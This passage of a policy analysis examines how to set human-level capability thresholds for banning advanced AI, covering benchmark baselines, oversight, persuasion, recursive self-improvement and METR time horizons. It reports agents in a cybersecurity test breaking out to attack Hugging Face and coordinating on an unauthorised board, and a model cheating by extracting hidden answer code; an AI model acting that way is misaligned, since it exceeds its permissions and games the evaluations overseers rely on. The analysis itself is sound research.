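ARC-AGI-2 is a set of grid puzzles in which the test-taker works out a hidden rule from a few examples. Its human score can correctly be reported as around 60% or as 100%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 members of the public, who solved 62% of the puzzles they attempted. That figure includes many puzzles the researchers later rejected. Success on the final set was 66% or 75%, depending on how the results are grouped. The 100% figure means that each task was solved by at least two people.

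But Chollet and colleagues kept a task only if at least two people had solved it, so the 100% score follows from how they chose the tasks. The average participant attempted about 33 of the 1,848 candidate tasks, so the score combines many people's results and does not measure how well any one person performs. The rule also lets in some very hard tasks. If only one person in ten can solve a task, a panel of ten still has about a 26% chance of including at least two people who solve it.

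The 62% figure is also uncertain, and may well be too low. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, on top of a fee of at least $115. This gave them a reason to skip hard puzzles for easier ones, and the researchers counted any puzzle viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt.

The meaning of the human score has also changed between versions of the benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers individually scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1. Ordinary people scored lower individually, but in *H-ARC* (2024), 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one of about ten online participants. According to the study, a larger group would probably have solved more.

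ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls the games "100% solvable by humans", again because at least two people finished each one, usually out of a panel of about ten. In its table for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended in a complete solution.

An ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of moves a player needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize first took that baseline from the second-best human player, then switched to the median player so that a single lucky run would not set the standard. On a bell curve, the second-best of ten people is on average about one standard deviation above the mean. The switch and a second scoring change together raised scores by only half a percentage point, but a score of 100% now represents typical play instead of unusually good play. VISTA explains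 that the median covers only people who completed the level.

A small panel can also lack the right specialist for a knowledge-based puzzle. In *ARCANA* (2026), a test of analogies, people averaged 69%, while 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two people. One puzzle depended on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one of six participants knew.

The International Mathematical Olympiad seems to avoid these problems, because it attracts exceptional people who prepare for years. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 42 out of 42 on that year's six problems. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores and 55 reached the gold-medal cutoff of 29 points.

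These results fit Morris and colleagues' levels closely. A gold medal puts a system above the 90th percentile of contestants, and a perfect score beats 659 of the 666, or 98.9%. But no system can show on this test that it is superhuman, because the maximum score is 42 and seven contestants reached it. All contestants are under 20, so the comparison leaves out professional mathematicians, who would be the natural group for a ban concerned with expert work.

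The claims also differ in quality. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) distinguishes Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's results, which the Olympiad's organisers marked, from perfect scores for four other systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor, Deedy Das, ran those four tests and had AI agents mark the proofs. Students get one attempt, on paper, in the same hours as everyone else. All the official AI entrants received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit within a deadline, without human help. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Huawei and Xiaohongshu did not publish enough detail for outsiders to compare how much computation their systems used or how many attempts they made.

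### Whether to freeze the baseline

Human performance also changes over time, largely because people get better tools. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in a comparison should have AI tools. As an example, they say that comparing a self-driving car with someone who drives without any modern safety aids would reveal little, because real drivers have those aids. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the AI system, but they recognise that this can spoil a test. A test of historical knowledge, for instance, becomes a test of searching once the internet is available.

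A drafter could freeze the baseline at what experts can do with, say, 2026 tools, or let it rise as the tools improve. Suppose that experts with tools score 60 on a test in 2026, that the best AI system scores 55, and that both gain five points a year. The system reaches the frozen baseline in 2027. It never reaches the rising baseline, even though by 2031 it scores 80, which is 20 points above the experts' 2026 score.

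The main argument for freezing the baseline is that much of the experts' improvement would come from AI, so progress in AI would keep raising the limit on AI. A moving baseline can also become circular if experts may use the system under test. They could submit its answers unchanged, so they should do at least as well as the system alone unless they make its answers worse. Hardly any system on the market could then count as superhuman.

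A regulator could avoid the circularity by retesting experts every few years without AI. But Morris and colleagues list loss of skill from over-reliance as a risk of AI tools. If experts did lose skills, the unaided baseline would fall, and the ban would start to cover systems that had not improved. Experts who are used to working without AI would also become harder to find.

The case for a moving baseline depends on the purpose of the ban. If the aim is to stop systems that could replace people wholesale or escape their control, the systems should be compared with what people can currently do using all the tools available to them. A baseline set before pocket calculators existed would have classed a calculator as superhuman at arithmetic. Similarly, a ban with a baseline fixed in 2026 might by 2036 cover systems that any competent engineer with ordinary software could outperform.

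Tests also become less useful as questions leak into training data and scores approach the maximum. Morris and colleagues therefore want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Testers cannot go back and give the new tasks to the experts of 2026, who would not have understood some of them, such as a task using a laboratory technique invented in 2030.

A regulator could replace a worn-out test without changing the threshold. New experts would take both the old test and the new one, using only software that was available on the cutoff date. Their results would show which score on the new test corresponds to the old threshold. This would be expensive, and it would become more artificial each year as people forgot how to use the old tools.

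The disagreement about purpose is harder to settle, but freezing the threshold looks like the safer default for a ban. Developers will complain if a frozen threshold becomes too strict, and a legislature can then raise it, whereas a moving threshold can become too loose without anyone noticing. The law should also say who may change the baseline. ARC Prize could replace the second-best player with the median one in a scoring update, and a regulator with the same freedom could move the threshold of a ban without a vote.

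## Whether danger rises sharply at human level

Measuring AI against human performance, whether the baseline is frozen or moving, makes sense if AI becomes much more dangerous at about the point where it matches people. If danger instead rises steadily with ability, or depends mostly on other things, a legislature could just as well put the line somewhere else.

Aguirre gives three reasons to think that human level is special: people would lose control of AI, AI would speed up its own development, and AI would replace people instead of assisting them. The reasons are largely independent and point to different levels of ability.

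### Checking work that nobody could have done

Aguirre asks how people could control something that they can neither understand nor predict. His worry can be set out as an argument:

1. People keep an AI system under control by checking its work and correcting its mistakes.
2. People can check work reliably only if they could have produced it themselves.
3. A superhuman system produces work that nobody could have produced.
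4. So nobody can keep a superhuman system under control by checking its work.

The second premise is the weak one, because checking is often much easier than producing. Anyone with a calculator can multiply two prime numbers and confirm the product, even if nobody could have found the primes from the product. A beginner who doesn't understand a chess program's moves can still see that it has won. A computer can check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's model formalised.

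People can check the results of all these tasks easily and reliably. They can't do this for advice on a pension reform, because the results take decades to appear and nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. The premise is far more plausible for such advice, so the level at which control weakens probably varies from task to task.

Control can also weaken well before AI is superhuman, because the people who check its work are rarely the best in the world. A hospital that uses AI to draft treatment plans will ask its own doctors to review them. Once the system is better than those doctors, they may miss subtle mistakes that a leading specialist would notice. And if the system drafts thousands of plans a day, there won't be enough such specialists to read them.

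### AI against champion debaters

Checking a system's work gives no protection if the system can talk its overseers out of their objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a person or an AI model. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinion, relative to a control group that chatted about something non-political, and how much further AI shifted it.

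| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. AI still had a larger estimated effect than any debater or member of the public.

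AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The slowed model was about as persuasive as the best humans in the study, so it was arguably at top-human level. At full speed, the same model beat all of them, but both versions would score the same on an intelligence axis that measured only the quality of the work.

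The volume of claims also makes checking harder. At full speed, AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed. If a fact-checker needed five minutes per claim, one fast conversation would take about three hours to check. Participants judged accuracy poorly, as their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation.

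The results may not carry over fully to professional overseers. The participants were paid volunteers in online surveys, and AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). Most of AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months. But an overseer could still be persuaded to approve a harmful request before the effect faded.

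### AI that does AI research

According to Aguirre, AI will reach a critical threshold for much faster progress when it is as competent at AI research as human researchers. The argument has four steps:

1. AI improves largely because researchers find better methods.
2. An AI system that matches the researchers could do this work in thousands of copies, day and night.
3. Each improved system would be better at finding the next improvement.
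4. So progress would accelerate once AI matched researchers, and AI would soon leave human ability far behind.

The mathematician I. J. Good made a similar argument in 1965 and concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Senior people in the industry are now paying attention to the possibility. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their involvement is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it gives little evidence of how capable AI would have to be to start an explosion.

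Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that research also tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is larger.

Their model measures progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can reach the same capability with half the training computation. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of new discoveries by more than 1%, with the number of researchers and the supply of computing power held constant. The condition is:

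s + r × c > 1

Here s is the percentage by which a 1% gain in efficiency directly raises the discovery rate, leaving aside any help from better AI. A 1% gain in AI capability raises the discovery rate by r percent, and a 1% gain in efficiency raises AI capability by c percent. If s were 0.3, r were 0.5 and c were 1, the sum would be 0.8 and growth would gradually slow. Raising r to 0.8 would bring the sum to 1.1, and growth would accelerate.

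Cunningham and colleagues estimate where AI stands now using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall score for a model's performance on many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive, and they roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which would make research about 47% more productive, short of the roughly 88% needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

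The 9% estimate is based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and these vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated the gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported roughly 4 times for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the 9% has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

AI could accelerate AI research before it matches human researchers, if it raised their productivity enough. It could also match them without starting an intelligence explosion. If a company had enough computing power for only a hundred large experiments a month, a million artificial researchers might choose better experiments, but they couldn't run more of them.

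Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes the objection more directly, arguing that self-amplifying progress need not begin at any particular level of capability. He defines a number, R, that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. To calculate R, he takes the gain in research productivity that better AI could bring, multiplies it by the share that survives testing and other delays, and divides by the rate at which research gets harder.

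Suppose the potential gain is 3, half of it survives, and research gets harder at a rate of 2. Then R is 0.75. If the company reviews AI-written code more efficiently and the surviving share rises to 80%, R becomes 1.2. The company has crossed the boundary without changing its models, so no test of the models would detect it.

Companies can also cross the boundary together. If two developers each have an R of 0.7 on their own and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances, their combined R is 1.1. A regulator who examined either company separately would see nothing unusual.

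Crossing the boundary might not be dramatic. In Burtsev's model, an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R in each development cycle, however much computing power a company buys. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the limit is 50% every six months. The acceleration may also end when the remaining ideas become hard enough to find. The model is theoretical, and Burtsev does not estimate R for any real company.

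Human level still matters in research. As long as people must do one stage of the work, such as choosing which experiments to run, their pace can limit the whole process. AI that matched researchers at every stage would remove that limit, so acceleration would probably strengthen at that point, even if it had begun earlier.

But this level concerns AI research alone. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI improves quickly at AI research without improving much at other valuable work. A ban that applied only to systems at human level in every field might then come too late. Several developers' safety frameworks treat AI research as a separate danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, similarly proposes halting progress before AGI that could automate AI research, though its main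 aim is to prevent superintelligence.

### AI that replaces workers

Aguirre also fears that AI will replace people wholesale and concentrate power in a handful of companies. The case for a boundary at human level is as follows:

1. As long as AI can't do some part of a job, an employer needs a person for that part, and AI makes the person more productive.
2. Once AI does every part as well and more cheaply, the employer has no economic reason to keep the person.
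3. People's incomes, and much of their political influence, depend on others needing their work.
4. So harm increases sharply when AI matches workers in every role.

The change may be less sudden than this suggests. Imagine a job with ten parts that take equal time, of which AI takes over nine at almost no cost. One person can now do the work of ten. If customers want ten times as much of the product, nobody loses a job. If they want no more than before, nine out of ten workers lose their jobs before AI can do the whole job, and only the remaining tenth lose theirs once it can.

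Employers also consider more than ability. Cunningham and colleagues count research as automatable only when AI can match people at equal cost, and add that slow adoption or regulation could keep people employed even then. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

Replacement can also begin in a single occupation. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a separate experiment with canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21 pence. A charity that raises money by text message could therefore use AI instead of canvassers before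 AI can do every job.

Even so, the last few roles AI takes over matter more than the first. A canvasser who loses a job to AI can look for work that AI does badly. That option disappears only when AI can do nearly everything employers pay for, which is a real boundary even if AI approaches it gradually.

The relevant standard is an ordinary worker. If AI were better than 60% of the people in every profession, and cheaper, employers could replace most workers. A ban that took effect only when AI matched the best humans would come after much of the harm it was meant to prevent.

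### How quickly AI crosses the human range

These arguments treat expert, top-human and superhuman performance as clearly separate stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and his colleagues work, disputed this view in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He argues that a "village idiot" and Einstein, who have nearly the same brain, are much closer to each other in intelligence than either is to a chimpanzee or to the most intelligent possible minds. People imagine the two men at opposite ends of a long scale. Bostrom presents a similar argument in *Superintelligence*.

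If the human range is so narrow, AI might cross it almost at once. The difference between expert and top-human level would then hardly matter, because a system that reached expert level would soon surpass the best humans.

AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI, disagrees. It argues in *The range of human intelligence* that harmful mutations could produce large differences in performance between people whose brains have almost the same design, just as removing a random part can ruin a machine. That doesn't make a working machine easy to build or improve.

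AI Impacts also measured how long AI took to cross the human range in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), using Elo ratings, the standard measure of a chess player's strength. A beginner has about 800 points, and the highest human rating is 2,882. Computers reached beginner level by 1957 and passed the best human rating in 2006.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts) also found that AI took decades to cross the human range. The exception is image recognition, covered in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020).

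| Task | Start of the human range | End of the human range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, by 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Superhuman, 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
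| ImageNet, identifying objects in photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

The dates are less precise than they look. The starting point for chess comes from an unsourced diagram. For ImageNet, the untrained standard is based on five people, including staff and friends, and the upper standard on a single trained person, so 2015 is not the year in which AI passed everyone. The end date for chess depends on how "superhuman" is defined, because Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, nine years before any program was rated higher than every human. During those nine years, a ban on superhuman chess programs could have led to litigation over which definition applied.

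Chess programs did not improve much faster once they passed human level. They gained about 43 rating points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best rating rose from 2,902 to 3,558. Chess programs don't design their successors, so this is evidence against a natural jump at human level but not against the self-improvement argument.

Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein. The histories don't refute his separate claim about the space above Einstein. AI Impacts found no known upper limit to chess performance.

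The histories may also be a poor guide to general-purpose AI. AI Impacts notes that most of its examples are board games and that self-improvement could make later crossings much faster. Modern systems do seem to improve quickly. In about a year, OpenAI's models went from below the expert average on GPQA Diamond to well above it. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen about sixteenfold since the index launched, partly because testing conditions improved.

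The faster AI crosses the human range, the less warning a threshold set within that range would give. If a professional chess player has about 2,200 points, a program improving at the historical average rate would have reached expert level about 16 years before superhuman level. On ImageNet, AI took only three years to go from the performance of an untrained human to that of a trained one. If general-purpose AI moves at the faster pace, a regulator who waits for proof that a system has reached expert level may be dealing with its superhuman successor by the time the case ends.

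### Specific abilities, speed and numbers

A system can cause serious harm without matching people at everything. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

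These agents were not superior to people in every field. Even GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, fell short of professionals on most Remote Labor Index projects. The attack required hacking skill, many copies of the agents, and enough independence for them to act without permission. An intelligence test would cover only the hacking skill.

Dangerous abilities also reach human level at different times. AI could beat champion debaters in text conversations and outscore virologists on an exam while it still failed at most freelance projects. A threshold based on overall ability could therefore take effect too late for hacking and too early for office work.

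A defender of a human-level line could reply that a ban on highly capable general systems is meant to prevent a permanent loss of control, while narrower rules can deal with harms such as hacking or biological weapons. A permanent loss of control probably requires a system with many abilities at once. A system that is brilliant at hacking but can't keep its own data centres running still depends on people, who can refuse to help. It would stop depending on them only when it matched them in the last field where it needed their help.

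This is a good reason to care about breadth as well as peak ability. But a system might get people's help by paying, deceiving or persuading them, and AI is already good at persuasion. An AI's dependence on people is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks, and may fail before AI can do everything itself.

### Which line each argument supports

The arguments support different thresholds, and they also require a regulator to measure ability in different fields.

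| Argument | When the danger would rise | Line it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Checking, if the world's best people oversee AI | When even they can't tell good work from bad | Superhuman |
| Checking, if ordinary professionals oversee AI | When AI is better than those professionals | Expert level |
| Self-improvement | When AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset its growing difficulty | Expert level in AI research, or lower |
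| Replacement | When AI does nearly every job as well as an ordinary worker, and more cheaply | Expert level across nearly all jobs |

An expert-level threshold has the broadest support. The case for it is strongest in AI research, because a system that does this work well could affect how fast every other AI ability improves. The case is weaker for any other single profession. For example, AI that matches ordinary accountants threatens their jobs but not human control.

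A superhuman threshold makes sense only if checking is the main concern and the best people actually do the checking. It would also do almost nothing about the other two dangers, since a system would surpass ordinary researchers and workers long before it surpassed every human.

Top-human level, which Aguirre uses in his summary, doesn't correspond to a distinct danger in any of these arguments. It is easier to defend as a safety margin below superhuman level, where only a few people are still qualified to check the AI's work. How much protection that margin gives depends on how fast AI is improving. At the pace of computer chess, it might have lasted for years, but a general-purpose system could cross it between one model release and the next.

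## Best attempt or dependable performance

Whichever human level a legislature chooses, it must also decide how often a system has to reach that level. Suppose qualified engineers average 70 points on a design task, and an AI system makes five attempts and scores 95, 80, 60, 55 and 10. Its best attempt is well above the engineers' average, but its typical attempt is below that average and its worst is far below.

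Aguirre's wording doesn't settle which of these results should count. In Appendix D, he refers to the tasks a system does best but doesn't specify how many of its attempts at those tasks must succeed. His description of expert-competitive AI, which would do "technical work you can count on" and only rarely make dumb mistakes, implies some standard of reliability, but he doesn't put a number on it.

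### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability p, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k attempts succeed is:

p^k

A system that succeeds only 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, so it will probably solve a problem for anyone who can pick out the good attempt. But an employer who needs eight jobs all done correctly probably won't get that from a system that succeeds 90% of the time, because its chance of eight successes in a row is only 43%.

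In Aguirre's 20-step task, a worker who is 97% reliable at each step completes the whole task about half the time. This follows the second formula, with steps in place of attempts. Aguirre uses the example to argue that people underestimate how reliable they are. To complete the task 99 times out of 100, the worker would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

People achieve such results partly by noticing their mistakes. If the worker catches and fixes half of them, the completion rate rises from 54% to 74%, and if nine in ten, to 94%. AI agents have improved in the same way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) attributes agents' progress on long tasks mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, and stronger reasoning and tool use.

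But one mistake can also lead to more. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which early errors raised the error rate at later steps. This happened in models that answer without reasoning first, while Qwen3's accuracy in reasoning mode stayed fairly stable up to the 100th turn. Asking a model to reconsider can also lead it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can therefore underestimate or overestimate the success rate for the whole task.

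The formulas can also mislead because some tasks are much harder for a model than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table assumes that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on the mixed group.

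| Result on a randomly chosen task | If every task were a coin toss | With METR's three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in six attempts | 98% | 66% |
| Success on all six attempts | 2% | 34% |

A regulator who knew only the 50% average would overestimate how much retries help and how erratic the model is.

A score that counts only tasks completed correctly on every attempt is just as hard to interpret on its own. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If the questions were all equally hard for the model, its success rate on a single attempt would be about 91%. If it always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong, the rate would be only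 62.5%. Developers should therefore report the single-attempt rate as well.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon builds a success rate into the measure of ability. METR estimates it in five steps:

1. It collects over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For some tasks, METR relies on estimates instead.
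3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

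The choice of success rate has a large effect on a model's measured capability. Using its original set of tasks, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of up to 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. A ban on systems that can do four-hour tasks would cover the model if the required success rate were 50%. At 80%, the model would fall short of the threshold by a factor of about nine.

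The table adds two earlier models. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are from *The Ineliminable Anchor*, and those for GPT-5 are from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post that cites METR's report.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the agent failed at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 55 min | About 20 min | 18 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
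| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min |

The last column tests an idea from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate would fall exponentially with task length. It would be 25% at twice the 50% horizon and 80% at about a third of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly fits this pattern, but Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is less than a third of the predicted length. A likely explanation is that it fails some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length.

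METR's time-horizon estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR considers the trends at 50% and 80% very similar across the models it has tested. Still, between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes, so a regulator could see rapid progress or almost none, depending on which horizon it used.

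METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be very sensitive to a few broken tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, an S-shaped curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the 50% and 80% points, gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, while a constant failure rate gives about four minutes. A statute requiring 99% reliability would depend on a number that varies 37-fold with the choice of curve.

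Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. All three 80% horizons in the table fall in this flat region, where success depends little on task length, so the exact point where a model crosses 80% is hard to determine.

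The estimates also depend on the set of tasks, though less in this case. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. A law that set a threshold in hours would have to specify the tasks as well as the success rate.

### When a model cheats

A success rate also depends on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

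| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR warns that none of these is a robust measurement. The two larger values are also far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its tasks unreliable. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

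A ban that started at a 40-hour horizon would not cover Sol if cheating counted as failure, but would cover it under either of the other methods. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual method, suits a test of dependability because a program that merely fools the tests is useless to the employer who ordered it. It is less suited to testing the model's best performance, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Testers could close the loophole and run the task again. Otherwise, a developer whose model cheats often could benefit from the lower score.

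### From RE-Bench to real research

The time limit can also determine whether AI agents or humans perform better. In 2024, METR's RE-Bench compared agents with human experts on open-ended problems in machine-learning research. The agents quickly found decent solutions and outperformed the experts when both had little time, but the experts made better use of extra hours and overtook them when both had a lot. A long time budget could consist of several separate attempts, of which only the best counted, so RE-Bench measured best attempts more than dependable performance.

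METR has since included RE-Bench problems in its time-horizon tasks, and AI has become much better at long tasks of this kind. Kwa and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o3 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 110 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, uses a set that includes much longer tasks. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task the leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

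The improvement is much clearer where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update also included tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

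Automatic checking lets developers train a model on millions of attempts with clear feedback, and it lets users run the finished model many times and keep the answer that works. AI's best attempts will therefore probably surpass experts in coding, mathematics and hacking before they do in other fields. In work that only an expert can judge, a good attempt is worth less because an expert has to find it among the bad ones.

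Results from inside an AI company are also less impressive than METR's horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On this work, the 50% horizon was at most a few hours in October, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Success also varied with the kind of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code to run finished models.

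These differences help explain why success falls so slowly as tasks get longer. If mistakes came at a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% would become about 21% instead of 35%. As with GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the agents seem dependable at some kinds of work and poor at others. An employer can plan around that more easily than around random failures, because it can give the agents only the work they do well.

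In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks AI can do, and that the gap is growing. He blames automatic scoring, which favours tidy tasks over messy ones. METR largely agrees about the tasks, saying that its horizons compare AI with a newcomer to a project, such as a freelancer, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Naam's title is too harsh, though, because METR's figures can be right about its own tasks and still be a poor guide to office work. OpenAI's figures also show rapid progress, with success on the shorter tasks doubling in seven months.

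### Go programs that lose to weak players

A system can also be far better than people in normal use and still fail badly against someone who looks for its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any professional. The opponent won almost every game, even though amateurs could beat it. A strong amateur then learned the opponent's style of play and beat KataGo too.

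Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested several defences, including further training against such opponents. The defences worked fairly well against the attack they were designed to stop, but newly trained opponents still beat the defended programs.

Whether the Go program KataGo is superhuman depends on how its opponents play. It would beat every professional who played in the usual way, but it would lose to some much weaker players who knew its weakness. If "superhuman" required a system to win against every possible strategy, perhaps no Go program would qualify, although programs have been stronger than the best professionals for years. A developer could then avoid a ban by finding and publishing one reliable way to defeat its own system.

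A legislature should therefore allow a system to count as having reached the threshold despite such failures. Even a known weakness might not let people stop a dangerous system. Wang and colleagues could train their opponent against KataGo repeatedly, but people who had lost control of a system might get only one attempt. The developer or the system itself might also have already fixed the weakness.

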